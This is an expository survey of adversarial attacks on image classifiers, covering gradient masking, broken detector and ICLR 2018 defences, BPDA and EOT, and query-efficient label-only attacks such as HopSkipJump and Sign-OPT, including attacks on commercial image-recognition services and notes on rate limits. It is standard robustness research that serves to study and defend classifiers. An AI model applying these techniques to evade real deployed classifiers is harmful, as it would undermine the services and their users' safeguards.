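*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot and others, introduced the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. A nearest-neighbour classifier is a simple case. It copies the label of the most similar training example, so its output stays constant until a different example becomes the most similar. As with the linear classifier that outputs only +1 or −1, masking leaves the decision boundary where it was, so the attacker only needs another way to find it.

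Papernot's team trained a substitute network on labels that the target returned, ran FGSM on the substitute and submitted the resulting images to the target. Against distilled networks, FGSM failed when run directly but succeeded through the substitute at every temperature they tried. Against a network trained on FGSM examples with an epsilon of 0.15, FGSM with an epsilon of 0.4 succeeded on 43% of images directly and 71% through the substitute. An attacker with full access can always run the substitute attack too, so a higher success rate with less access means that the direct attack was faulty. When the training epsilon was raised to 0.3, the rates were 30% directly and 10% through the substitute.

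Such transfer attacks work when the boundaries of the two models are close together. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how close. They moved from an image x in a fixed direction, in steps of 0.05, until a model f changed its label, and recorded the distance as MinDist(f, x). The inter-boundary distance between two models in that direction is

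|MinDist(f₁, x) − MinDist(f₂, x)|

If, moving away from an image in one direction, one model's label changes at a distance of 1.6 and the other's at 2.0, the inter-boundary distance is 0.4. The three directions tested were towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest test image of another class, and towards a random input with another label. For most pairs of models, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the image in all three directions.

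They then measured how adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, changed this distance. In the adversarial direction, the average L2 distance between the boundaries of two undefended MNIST networks was 0.32. When the second network was adversarially trained, it was 0.63. The undefended network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, so even if the second boundary always lay farther out, a change of 1.64 + 0.63 = 2.27 would typically cross both. The attack moved each image by 5, more than twice as far. An attack that stopped just past the first boundary could easily have fallen short of the second.

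In the Carlini–Wagner attack, the confidence parameter κ controls how far past the decision boundary the attack pushes an input. Nearly all its adversarial examples transferred between two ordinary MNIST networks at a κ of about 20, but transferring them to a distilled network required a κ of 40.

Adversarial examples do not always transfer between models, however. For one pair of fully connected networks, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 mutually perpendicular directions in which perturbing an input made the first network misclassify it. An average of 25 of these also worked on the second network. For a pair of convolutional networks, the usual design for images, the averages were 15 and 2. They also built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence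 works.

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) agreed with critics that attackers could evade their defence, and named gradient masking as one cause. They proposed a version that keeps the temperature T at 1 and adds a class for suspicious inputs. On MNIST, transfer attacks did about as well against this version as direct attacks, which they took as a sign that it did not mask gradients. They called the evaluation preliminary.

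### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

Other researchers tried to recognise adversarial examples and reject them, without having to label them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. The inventors of seven had not released code, so they rebuilt those detectors themselves. They used their own L2 attack, always with a chosen wrong label, and considered three attackers:

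- A *zero-knowledge* attacker does not know that a detector exists and attacks the bare classifier.
- A *perfect-knowledge* attacker knows the classifier, the detector and all their weights.
- A *limited-knowledge* attacker knows how the defender trained the detector but has neither its weights nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a copy on similar data, attacks the copy and relies on transfer.

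Even against the zero-knowledge attacker, six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had reported. One detector, a small network that reads the classifier's inner layers, had caught 99% of examples from FGSM and Papernot's attack. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

To evade a detector as well as the classifier, the perfect-knowledge attacker needs a loss that covers both. Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as one more class, whose logit is

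(D(x) + 1) · (largest logit of the classifier)

where D(x) is positive when the detector raises an alarm. If the largest logit is 4.1 and D(x) is 0.5, the extra class gets 6.15 and wins. If D(x) is −0.5, it gets 2.05 and loses. The attacker can then run the ordinary attack on the enlarged classifier, and any input that it labels "dog" fools both parts. With this and similar losses they evaded all ten detectors. The table gives the average L2 change that the attack needed without and with the detector, for the cases where they reported both.

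| Detector | Data set | Result against the zero-knowledge attacker | L2 change, perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | MNIST | catches 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | catches 98% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network reading inner layers | CIFAR-10 | catches 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Density of inner-layer values | MNIST | effective | 2.05 → 3.81 |
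| Disagreement under random dropout | MNIST | catches 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Disagreement under random dropout | CIFAR-10 | catches 95% | about 0.2 → 1.1 |

The dropout detector was the hardest to beat. It runs the network many times, switching off random units each time, and rejects the input if the outputs vary too much. The first adaptive attack added this variation to the combined loss, but the detector still caught 60% of the inputs it produced. A defender who tried only this attack could have reported that an adaptive attack had failed. Carlini and Wagner found that the variation, calculated from probabilities, changed by orders of magnitude during the search, so no single constant could balance it against the size of the change to the input. They instead fixed several random versions of the network and searched for an input that all of them gave the target label, which succeeded 98%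 of the time.

They considered it the only detector they had not completely broken. On MNIST, people could begin to notice the changes, while on CIFAR-10 they stayed invisible. The defence made a full-knowledge attack about as hard as a transfer attack. But transfer attacks also worked, and on MNIST a limited-knowledge attacker succeeded 98% of the time with an average change of 4.23.

Several detectors relied on a property that earlier researchers had seen in adversarial examples and assumed was general. One used principal component analysis, which describes each image as a mixture of fixed patterns, ordered from most to least variable across the data set. On MNIST, adversarial examples contained unusually large amounts of the last patterns. These consist mostly of border pixels, which are almost always black in real MNIST images but slightly brighter after an attack. On CIFAR-10 the difference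 disappeared, and on MNIST an attacker could avoid detection by changing only the first patterns.

Another detector estimated how typical an image's inner-layer values were for its label. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples scored as more typical than the originals. Both detectors relied on properties that came from the data set or from the attacks researchers had used. An adversarial example doesn't need to have either property, so an attacker can look for examples without it.

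### Obfuscated gradients

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, announced its accepted papers in January 2018. Zeus News reported that three days later Anish Athalye, a first-year graduate student at MIT, put up a web page saying that seven of the new defences were broken. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine accepted papers that claimed robustness to white-box attacks without proof. They found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from a defence's design rather than from training. Obfuscated gradients take three forms.

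**Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step that has no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its inventors wanted to break up the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. In their own tests, the encoding combined with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy under a white-box attack but only 67% under a transfer attack, which was a warning sign because the white-box attack should have been the stronger of the two.

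Athalye and colleagues attacked such defences with the *backward pass differentiable approximation*, or BPDA. A network computes its output in a forward pass and its gradient in a backward pass through the same steps in reverse. BPDA keeps the real defence in the forward pass and puts a smooth stand-in for the troublesome step in the backward pass. If the defence first applies a step g that changes the input only slightly and then a classifier f, the stand-in can be "no change at all", which gives

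gradient of f(g(x)) at x ≈ gradient of f at the point g(x)

Suppose the linear classifier with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 first rounds both inputs to whole numbers. At (3, 1) the score is still 8, but small changes to the inputs don't affect it, so the gradient is zero. BPDA ignores the rounding in the backward pass and gets the gradient (3, 4). Steps of length 0.5 in the opposite direction lead to (2.7, 0.6), (2.4, 0.2), (2.1, −0.2) and (1.8, −0.6). After rounding, their scores are 8, 1, 1 and −3, so the fourth step changes the label.

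The attack has to keep the rounding in the forward pass. An attacker who removed it from both passes would stop at (2.03, −0.29), just across the original boundary. The defence rounds that point to (2, 0), where the score is 1 and the label is unchanged. Athalye and colleagues likewise found that replacing a defence in both passes worked far less well or not at all.

**Stochastic gradients** occur when a defence makes random choices for each input, so a gradient computed once reflects only one set of choices. A test that uses a single gradient step or a few fixed random patterns is a warning sign. One defence randomly resized each image and padded it with a random border. Its inventors tested it by attacking a small set of fixed patterns. The resulting adversarial examples worked on those patterns but often failed on new ones.

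The remedy is *expectation over transformation*, or EOT, which Athalye and others had introduced in 2017. If the defence draws a random transformation t, the attacker follows the gradient of the average output, which equals the average of the gradients:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

The attacker estimates the right-hand side from a sample of draws at every step. Suppose a defence tosses a coin to decide which input of the linear classifier to double, sets the other to zero, and bases its label on the average score over many tosses. At (3, 1) the score is 13 or 3, and the average is 8. A single draw gives a gradient of (6, 0) or (0, 8), which leaves out the effect of one input. The average of the two gradients is (3, 4), the gradient of the undefended classifier.

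**Vanishing and exploding gradients** arise when a defence runs a long loop before classifying. The gradient through the loop is a product of many factors, and a hundred factors of 0.9 multiply to about 0.00003, while a hundred of 1.1 multiply to almost 14,000. Defense-GAN, for example, searches for the nearest image that a generator network can produce and classifies that image instead of the input. In its inventors' tests, the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time, even with no limit on the size of the change. Such a low rate is a warning sign, because an attacker who may change the image without limit can always succeed.

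BPDA can often skip such a loop. The other remedy is reparameterisation, where the attacker searches only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged. Suppose a loop moves every point to the line x₂ = x₁ − 2 before the linear classifier scores it. Each point on the line has the form (z, z − 2) and scores 7z − 13. The attacker can lower z from 3 to just below 13/7, about 1.86, and reach label B without computing a gradient through the loop.

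Any of these defences may also be masking gradients if one-step attacks beat attacks with many steps, if random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, or if allowing much larger perturbations does not produce many more successes. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that their list of warning signs may not catch every case.

### How the ICLR defences fared

Six of the seven defences with obfuscated gradients failed completely and one failed partially, all under the threat models their inventors had chosen. The L-infinity budget is 0.031 (about 8/255) for the CIFAR-10 rows, except the last, which uses 0.015.

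| Defence | Data set | Accuracy the inventors reported under attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | adaptive attack never succeeded | 5% |
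| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | tested only with one-step attacks | 0% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | over 95% | 55% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

In the ninth paper, Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training with PGD, which kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Only this defence and cascade adversarial training performed as claimed. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training lowered accuracy to 30%, because its inventors had trained the network against their own weak attack.

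Defense-GAN resisted the attacks best, partly by accident. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images its generator could produce. A perfect search for the closest generator image would have returned these unchanged, but Defense-GAN's imprecise search changed them slightly, which often undid the attack. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time.

The inventors had tested their defences. Athalye and colleagues noted in the slides for a conference talk that evaluation filled about half of most of the papers. But no fixed set of test inputs can stand in for an attacker who responds to the defence. The problem persisted. In *yet another broken defense*, Carlini (2024) described a defence that was accepted at a leading conference and that its inventors repaired repeatedly. Changing one line of code broke it for the third time.

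### Objections and a correction

Some researchers had argued in advance that stronger attacks on their defences were infeasible. Those who proposed random resizing wrote that attacking a much larger set of random patterns would be "computationally impossible" and might not converge. Athalye and colleagues used EOT against this defence and produced their chosen wrong label on every image, even when they counted only examples that succeeded ten times out of ten. The team behind PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more probable ones before classifying it, had dismissed attacks on the whole system because of vanishing gradients and the computation required, but BPDA avoided both problems.

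Two objections concerned what the researchers had claimed for their methods. The researchers who proposed the method based on local intrinsic dimensionality, which examines the distances between an input and its neighbours, said they had never meant it as a defence. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged this but tested the method anyway, because the paper presented it as hard to evade. The detector accepted as ordinary 97% of high-confidence adversarial examples made without any regard for it, against 98% of unaltered images. The researchers who proposed the input transformations said their defence might be stronger if the attacker did not know exactly how one of the transformations, which rebuilds an image from patches of clean images, worked. That would be a different threat model, and Athalye and colleagues' result does not rule out that the defence is stronger under it.

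Athalye and colleagues answered further objections in their slides. They conceded that they had broken the parts of some defences only separately, but argued that combining weak defences seldom makes a strong one unless each covers the others' weaknesses. They also admitted that they had not usually tried the defences together with adversarial training. On whether they had rebuilt the defences correctly, they said that they had reproduced the original results with the original attacks and shown their findings to the inventors. They allowed that they might still be wrong, and pointed to their public code.

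They were wrong about one defence, stochastic activation pruning, which switches off random units in each layer, keeps those with large values more often, and scales up those that remain. Its inventors had specified that the label should come from an average over many runs. Carlini's version left out the averaging and, to restore accuracy on ordinary images, sampled twice as many units as the inventors had prescribed. Dhillon, one of the inventors, and Carlini, one of the attackers, corrected the error in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020). Against the correct version, the 2018 attack produced its target label less than half the time, even after 10,000 steps.

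They then looked for signs of masking. Adversarial examples made on the undefended network fooled the defended one 70% of the time, more often than the direct attack had. They therefore used BPDA, keeping the pruning in the forward pass and omitting it in the backward pass, and accuracy fell to 0.1%. This confirmed the original verdict on the defence, which the 2018 experiment had not established.

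Dhillon and Carlini say nobody would have found the error if both teams had not released their code. They also warn against treating BPDA as a fix for every failed attack. BPDA deliberately uses an incorrect gradient, and in many cases it makes an attack weaker.

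## 2017 to 2026: attacks that see only the predicted label

Companies that offer classifiers as online services rarely release the weights, and many return only a label, so gradient attacks cannot be run on these classifiers. Transfer attacks are possible, but the attacker has to train a substitute model on suitable data, and the substitute's decision boundary may not be close enough to the target's. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) noted in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that no effective label-only attack existed for deep networks on natural photographs, and proposed one.

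In the linear example, with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, an attacker who saw only labels found the boundary by repeatedly halving the segment between (3, 1), labelled A, and (0, 0), labelled B. Each query halves the segment, so locating the boundary to within a distance a on a segment of length L takes log₂(L/a) queries, rounded up. This segment is 3.16 long, so nine queries locate the boundary to within 0.01 and twelve to within 0.001.

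The attacker can therefore measure the distance to the boundary in any chosen direction, but finding a good direction among thousands of dimensions is difficult. From (3, 1) the boundary is 2.67 away going left, 2.0 going down and 1.6 along the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. For a flat boundary, the distance in any direction is the margin divided by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the normal. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/55, so the boundary is about 55 times as far away as the margin. Brendel and colleagues mention random line searches but dismiss them because the changes they find are orders of magnitude too large.

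### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts with an image that already has a wrong label and brings it closer to the original image. For an untargeted attack, it draws images of random noise until the classifier labels one differently from the original. For a targeted attack, it starts from any image of the target class. At each step of a random walk, it draws a random direction, moves a short way in that direction while keeping the same distance from the original, and then moves slightly towards the original. If the label is still wrong, it keeps the new point. Otherwise it goes back and draws again.

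In the linear example, suppose the attack has reached the boundary point (1.15, 0.38), which is 1.95 from (3, 1). Moving ten degrees one way along the circle around (3, 1) gives (1.29, 0.07), where the label is still B. The boundary in that direction is only 1.76 from (3, 1), so the attack can move closer to (3, 1). Moving ten degrees the other way gives (1.08, 0.71), where the label is A, so the attack discards that point.

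The attack sets the length of its sideways steps by checking how many of them keep the wrong label. If the boundary were flat, about half of small sideways steps would land on each side. If far fewer than half keep the wrong label, the boundary is curving noticeably at that scale, and the attack shortens the steps. If half or more do, it lengthens them. It adjusts its inward steps in a similar way, and has converged when their length shrinks to zero. Ten runs on one image ended at two different places, about equally far from the original.

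The results were close to those of gradient attacks. On ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, the median L2 change was about 15% larger than DeepFool's and a third smaller than the Carlini–Wagner attack's, which Brendel and colleagues ran with its default settings. The method works with any yes-or-no success criterion, such as whether the correct class has dropped out of the top five. Defences that only mask gradients, such as defensive distillation, offer little protection because the method never uses gradients.

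The Boundary Attack needed far more queries than attacks that use gradients. To converge on ResNet-50, it took 1.2 million forward passes through the network, while DeepFool took about 7 forward and 37 backward passes and the Carlini–Wagner attack took 16,000 of each. An attacker who only wants a convincing picture can stop much earlier. In one targeted run that began with a photograph of a Dalmatian, the image looked clearly like a cat after about 10,000 queries, while the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

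Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models, one for recognising brands and one for celebrities, using only the top label each returned. For a few images, the changes were as small as those for ImageNet networks. Most were 100 to 300 times as long, and some left slightly visible noise.

### Searching over directions

The Boundary Attack learns nothing from a rejected step except that it failed. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, turned the search into an ordinary minimisation problem. For a direction θ, they define

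g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 at which x + λ·θ/‖θ‖ gets a wrong label

In the linear example, g is 2.67 for "left" and 2.0 for "down", and its smallest value over all directions is the margin, 1.6. The label jumps as the input moves, but g usually changes continuously as the direction turns, so an attacker can minimise g with standard methods that use a function's values but not its gradients. OPT, the attack that does this, also works on ensembles of decision trees, which have no gradient, and found imperceptible changes for one such ensemble within 30,000 queries.

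To compute g for the first time, OPT moves outwards from x in equal steps until the label changes, then runs a binary search on the last interval. It takes the steps first because a line may cross the boundary several times, and a binary search of the whole line might find a later crossing. After that, the previous value of g is a good guess for a nearby direction, so the attack increases or decreases it by 1% at a time until the crossing lies between two points.

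OPT estimates the slope of g by comparing two directions:

slope along u ≈ (g(θ + βu) − g(θ)) / β

Here u is a random vector and β is small. Suppose θ is (−1, 0), or "left", u is (0, −1) and β is 0.1. In the new direction, (−1, −0.1), the boundary is 2.36 away instead of 2.67, so the slope is about −3.02. Moving θ along u by 0.4 times 3.02 gives (−1, −1.21), where the boundary is 1.60 away. On an image, a single random vector gives little information about the best direction, so OPT averages the estimates from 20 of them before it changes θ. Each estimate needs its own binary search, which takes tens of queries.

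Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, observed that the attack does not need the size of the slope. A single query at the old distance in a new direction shows whether that direction is better. In the example, a point 2.67 from (3, 1) in the direction (−1, −0.1) has a score of −1.02 and the label B, so the boundary in that direction is closer than 2.67. The same distance in the direction (−1, 0.1) gives a score of 1.10 and the label A, so the boundary is farther away. Sign-OPT repeats this test for 200 random vectors, multiplies each by its sign, adds them up, uses the sum to turn θ and only then runs a binary search. A variant that uses a support vector machine to find a single slope consistent with all 200 results performed about equally well.

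On CIFAR-10, after 4,000 queries, the average L2 change was 3.12 for the Boundary Attack, 0.77 for OPT and 0.26 for Sign-OPT. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which had full access to the network, averaged 0.25.

*ADBA* (2024) saves more queries by comparing two directions without finding the boundary in either. From (3, 1), a query 2.3 to the left returns A and a query 2.3 down returns B. Down is therefore the better direction, since the boundary is closer that way, though the attacker doesn't know the exact distances (2.67 to the left and 2.0 down). Finding this with two binary searches accurate to 0.01 would have taken about eighteen queries. If both queries return the same label, the attack has to try another distance, so a good first guess saves queries. A version of *ADBA* chooses the first distance from the typical distribution of boundary distances.

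### HopSkipJump

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) builds on the Boundary Attack's walk but also uses the rejected moves. Random probes around a point on the boundary fall on both sides of it, and their labels show which way the boundary faces. Round t of the attack has three steps.

1. Run a binary search on the line from the current wrongly labelled image to the original, and stop just on the wrong side of the boundary.
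2. Add 100·√t small random vectors to that point, one at a time, and query each result. Give a vector the sign +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct, then average the signed vectors. The components that lie along the boundary mostly cancel, which leaves an estimate of the normal.
3. Step away from the boundary along this estimate. The first step to try is the current distance from the original divided by √t, and the attack halves it until the new point has a wrong label.

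The binary search stops slightly past the boundary, so more probes may fall on one side than the other. The attack corrects for this by subtracting the average sign from every sign before combining the vectors.

In the linear example, suppose the attack starts at the boundary point (1.15, 0.38) and probes left, right, up and down. The left and down probes return B and the other two return A, so the average points diagonally down and to the left, eight degrees off the true normal. A step of 1.95 in that direction leads to (−0.22, −0.99). A binary search from there back towards the original input, (3, 1), ends 1.72 away from it, and a second round with the same four probes reduces this to 1.66. If the estimate never improved, the attack would settle at a distance of 1.62.

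Binary search uses few of the queries. Under the L2 norm, Chen and colleagues stop it when the interval has shrunk to d^(−3/2) of its original length, where d is the number of values in the image. The search then takes 18 queries on CIFAR-10 and 26 on a 224-by-224 ImageNet photograph, since the count grows only with the logarithm of d. The first five rounds of probing take 838 queries, so a budget of 1,000 allows about five rounds.

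With 1,000 queries, the L-infinity version of the attack brought roughly 70% of the adversarial examples for a CIFAR-10 network within the usual budget of 8/255, while the Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do so. Targeted attacks were much harder. On ImageNet, the median L2 change after 20,000 queries was 0.84 for untargeted attacks and 10.95 for targeted ones. Chen and colleagues suspect that a targeted run can get stuck because it must start from an arbitrary image of the target class.

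Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump came out within months of each other, and Cheng and colleagues found that the two attacks needed similar numbers of queries. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, while Sign-OPT sometimes ended with an adversarial example closer to the original input.

### Why so few queries are enough

It is surprising that a few hundred labels help at all in 3,072 dimensions, let alone 150,528. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, derive how good such an estimate is. If an attacker probes q perpendicular directions, chosen at random, and combines them by sign, the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient averages

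(1/d) · (2(q − 1)/π + 1)

With 100 probes on a CIFAR-10 image, this gives a cosine of about 0.14, or an angle of 82 degrees. On an ImageNet photograph the angle is almost 89 degrees. These are poor estimates, but the cosine for CIFAR-10 is still eight times that of a single random direction, and the attack makes a new estimate every round.

The calculation assumes that each label depends only on which side of a flat surface the probe falls. If the boundary had folds at the scale of the probes, the labels would reflect those folds instead of the overall slope. Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error that grows with the squares of the probe length, the dimension d and the rate at which the gradient changes from place to place. That rate is zero for a flat boundary, so the estimate points in the right direction on average. If the boundary is curved, the attacker has to keep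 the probes short, and Chen and colleagues make their length proportional to 1/d.

Earlier work by Alhussein Fawzi and others provided evidence that real boundaries are flat enough. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019) summarises the finding: the boundary has quite small curvature near adversarial examples.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured both distance and curvature in more detail in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and two copies of ResNet-50, one trained normally and one trained on adversarial examples with an L2 budget of 0.5. For each image, they used the weights to search for the shortest change that altered the label, then repeatedly for the shortest such change perpendicular to all the previous ones, up to fifty directions. The table shows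 how many of the 100 images had a boundary within a given L2 distance in the first direction and in the tenth.

| L2 distance | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
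| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

On most images, an L2 change of 0.25, about one brightness step per value, was enough to cross the ordinary network's boundary in ten perpendicular directions. Paiton and colleagues also tried 100 random mixtures of these directions. Between the original directions, the distance to the boundary mostly grew smoothly, though occasionally the boundary was much farther away. They conclude that adversarial examples are neither isolated points nor the result of thin spikes in the boundary, as earlier researchers had proposed.

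These distances also show that the boundary as a whole is not flat. If it were flat and the first direction were its normal, moving the image perpendicular to that direction would never reach the boundary. So either the boundary bends around the image, or the boundaries with several other classes all pass close to it.

Paiton and colleagues measured the bending using principal curvatures, which describe how sharply a surface curves in each of a set of perpendicular directions. They calculated these from the second derivatives of the difference between two logits, for 50 of the images and ten directions each. They used networks with smooth activation functions because the usual ones have no useful second derivatives. At every boundary point, the surface curved one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. Curvature was small within randomly chosen sets of directions and notably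 larger within the adversarial ones. It was also larger where the boundary separated an image from an adversarial example than where it separated two ordinary images. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter.

Random probing helps the attacker at first, because most random probes fall along directions in which the decision boundary is flat. The attack becomes harder as the search nears the original image, because the boundary is curved in the directions that still offer progress.

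The same work corrects Tramèr and colleagues' count of 44 mutually perpendicular adversarial directions. Tramèr's team clipped pixel values to the permitted range after choosing the directions, which changed the angles between them. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 images, no two clipped directions were exactly perpendicular, so the figure of 44 is not the count of independent directions it was meant to be.

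### Attacks that assume a flat boundary

Liu and colleagues' attack, qFool, relies on the flatness of the boundary. It adds random noise to the original image until the label changes, then uses binary search to find a nearby boundary point. It estimates the normal at that point from labels, much as HopSkipJump does, then returns to the original image and searches along the estimated normal. If the boundary is flat, the normal is the same everywhere, so this is the shortest path to the boundary. In the linear example, following the true normal at the boundary point (1.15, 0.38) from (3, 1) leads straight to the nearest boundary point, 1.6 away.

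The shortcut can fail completely on a curved boundary. On the earlier ellipse, where the score x₁² + 4x₂² − 4 is zero, the line from (3, 1) towards (0, 0) meets the boundary at (1.66, 0.55), which is 1.41 away. A line from (3, 1) along the normal direction at that point misses the ellipse, although the nearest boundary point is only 1.30 away. qFool therefore repeats the procedure from each better point it finds. Its targeted version instead moves along the boundary in small steps, because the original and a picture of the target class are too far apart for the boundary between them to be treated as flat.

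Flatness also lets an attacker search fewer dimensions. Liu and colleagues draw their probes only from smooth, low-frequency patterns, a small set that a given number of probes covers more evenly than the whole image space. They used qFool against Google's commercial image-recognition service. Searching mainly smooth patterns saves queries at first but may leave a larger change to the image in the end. Cheng and colleagues tested *Guessing Smart*, a version of the Boundary Attack that also favours smooth noise, on ResNet-50. After 4,000 queries its average L2 change was 16.7, smaller than Sign-OPT's 23.2. After 160,000 queries it had fallen only to 12.9, while Sign-OPT's was down to 1.2.

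Several later attacks use different geometric search methods. According to Xu and colleagues, GeoDA (2020) treats the boundary as a flat surface to estimate its normal, while SurFree (2021) skips the normal and tries directions chosen by geometric rules. CGBA (2023) searches along a semicircle instead of a straight path. As Khine, Li and colleagues describe it in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the semicircle runs from the original image to the current boundary point and bulges towards the estimated normal.

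If the boundary is flat, the boundary point nearest the original lies on the semicircle, because lines from that point to the two ends of the diameter meet at a right angle. If the boundary is curved, the semicircle still crosses it, because the path starts at a wrongly labelled point and ends at a correctly labelled one. No point on the semicircle is farther from the original than the starting point. On the ellipse, where the straight search missed, a semicircle between (3, 1) and (1.66, 0.55) crosses the boundary 1.32 from the original.

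### How far query counts have fallen

Comparing query counts across papers is unreliable. On ResNet-50, one paper reports an L2 change of 2.71 for the Boundary Attack after 20,000 queries, and another reports 17.40 after 30,000. The first figure is a median and the second is an average, which a few images with very large changes can dominate. The two teams also used different test images. Only figures from the same comparison show progress. The table lists untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs.

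| Comparison | L2 change | Queries | Boundary Attack | OPT | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, 2018 | average | about 125,000 | 5.98 | 4.71 | – |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2018 | average | about 250,000 | 3.77 | 3.11 | – |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2019 | average | 30,000 | 17.40 | 16.77 | Sign-OPT: 2.99 |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2019 | average | 160,000 | 4.62 | 4.27 | Sign-OPT: 1.21 |
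| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | median | 5,000 | 31.95 | 13.91 | HopSkipJump: 2.30 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | median | 20,000 | 2.71 | 5.26 | HopSkipJump: 0.84 |

OPT did only modestly better than the Boundary Attack in the first two comparisons, and did worse after 20,000 queries in the last. The large gain came in 2019, when Sign-OPT did better with 30,000 queries than either predecessor did with 160,000, and HopSkipJump did better with 5,000 than they did with 20,000. An L2 change of 3 on these photographs is about two brightness steps per value.

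Work since then has mostly reported budgets of 10,000 queries or fewer. Khine and colleagues test at 1,000 to 10,000, with Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump still among the attacks to beat. Their own attack runs CGBA's semicircular search on a compressed code of the image, which a trained autoencoder produces, and adds the decoded difference to the original picture. They measure structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. For untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, the averages were:

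| Attack | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.463 | 0.940 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.546 | 0.936 |
| CGBA | 0.682 | 0.892 |
| Khine and colleagues' attack | 0.977 | 0.997 |

The results in this table aren't comparable with those in the previous one, because an attack that minimises L2 length isn't designed to maximise structural similarity. That may be why CGBA falls behind the two older attacks at 10,000 queries. CGBA stayed ahead of both on a vision transformer, a different type of network. Unlike the others, the new attack needs an autoencoder trained on ImageNet, although the same autoencoder also worked for photographs from other collections.

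Xu and colleagues improved the search procedure instead. Their attack, ARS-OPT, minimises g as OPT does, but it also keeps a running record of its past movement, called momentum, and measures the slope at the point where momentum would take it next. They prove faster convergence under standard assumptions and report that their method needs fewer queries than thirteen earlier attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. A second version adds gradients from substitute models, so it is partly a transfer attack and again needs a suitable substitute.

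### Attacking a real service

Experiments usually let the attacker submit exact decimal values, but ordinary image files store only whole brightness steps. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, the length of a HopSkipJump probe is the current distance divided by d, the number of values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image at a distance of 0.56, that changes a typical value by less than a thousandth of a step. Once saved, all the probes would be identical and get the same label. The attacker has to use larger probes, but changing every value by one step has an L2 length of 0.22, about as long as the adversarial change that HopSkipJump reaches after 5,000 queries. At that scale the curvature of the boundary matters. Resizing and cropping cause similar trouble, since they blend or discard some of the attacker's changes before they reach the classifier.

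A service can also return somewhat random labels. Binary search works poorly on these because one early wrong answer sends it into the wrong half for good. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts HopSkipJump to such classifiers, so a defender cannot rely on randomness just because it makes HopSkipJump fail.

Queries take time and often cost money. In 2019, according to Chen and colleagues, Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, the 1.2 million queries of a fully converged Boundary Attack would have taken eleven hours for one image, and 1,000 queries 33 seconds. Rate limits were an obstacle to the first attacks of this kind but are a weak one now, unless the attacker wants thousands of adversarial images.

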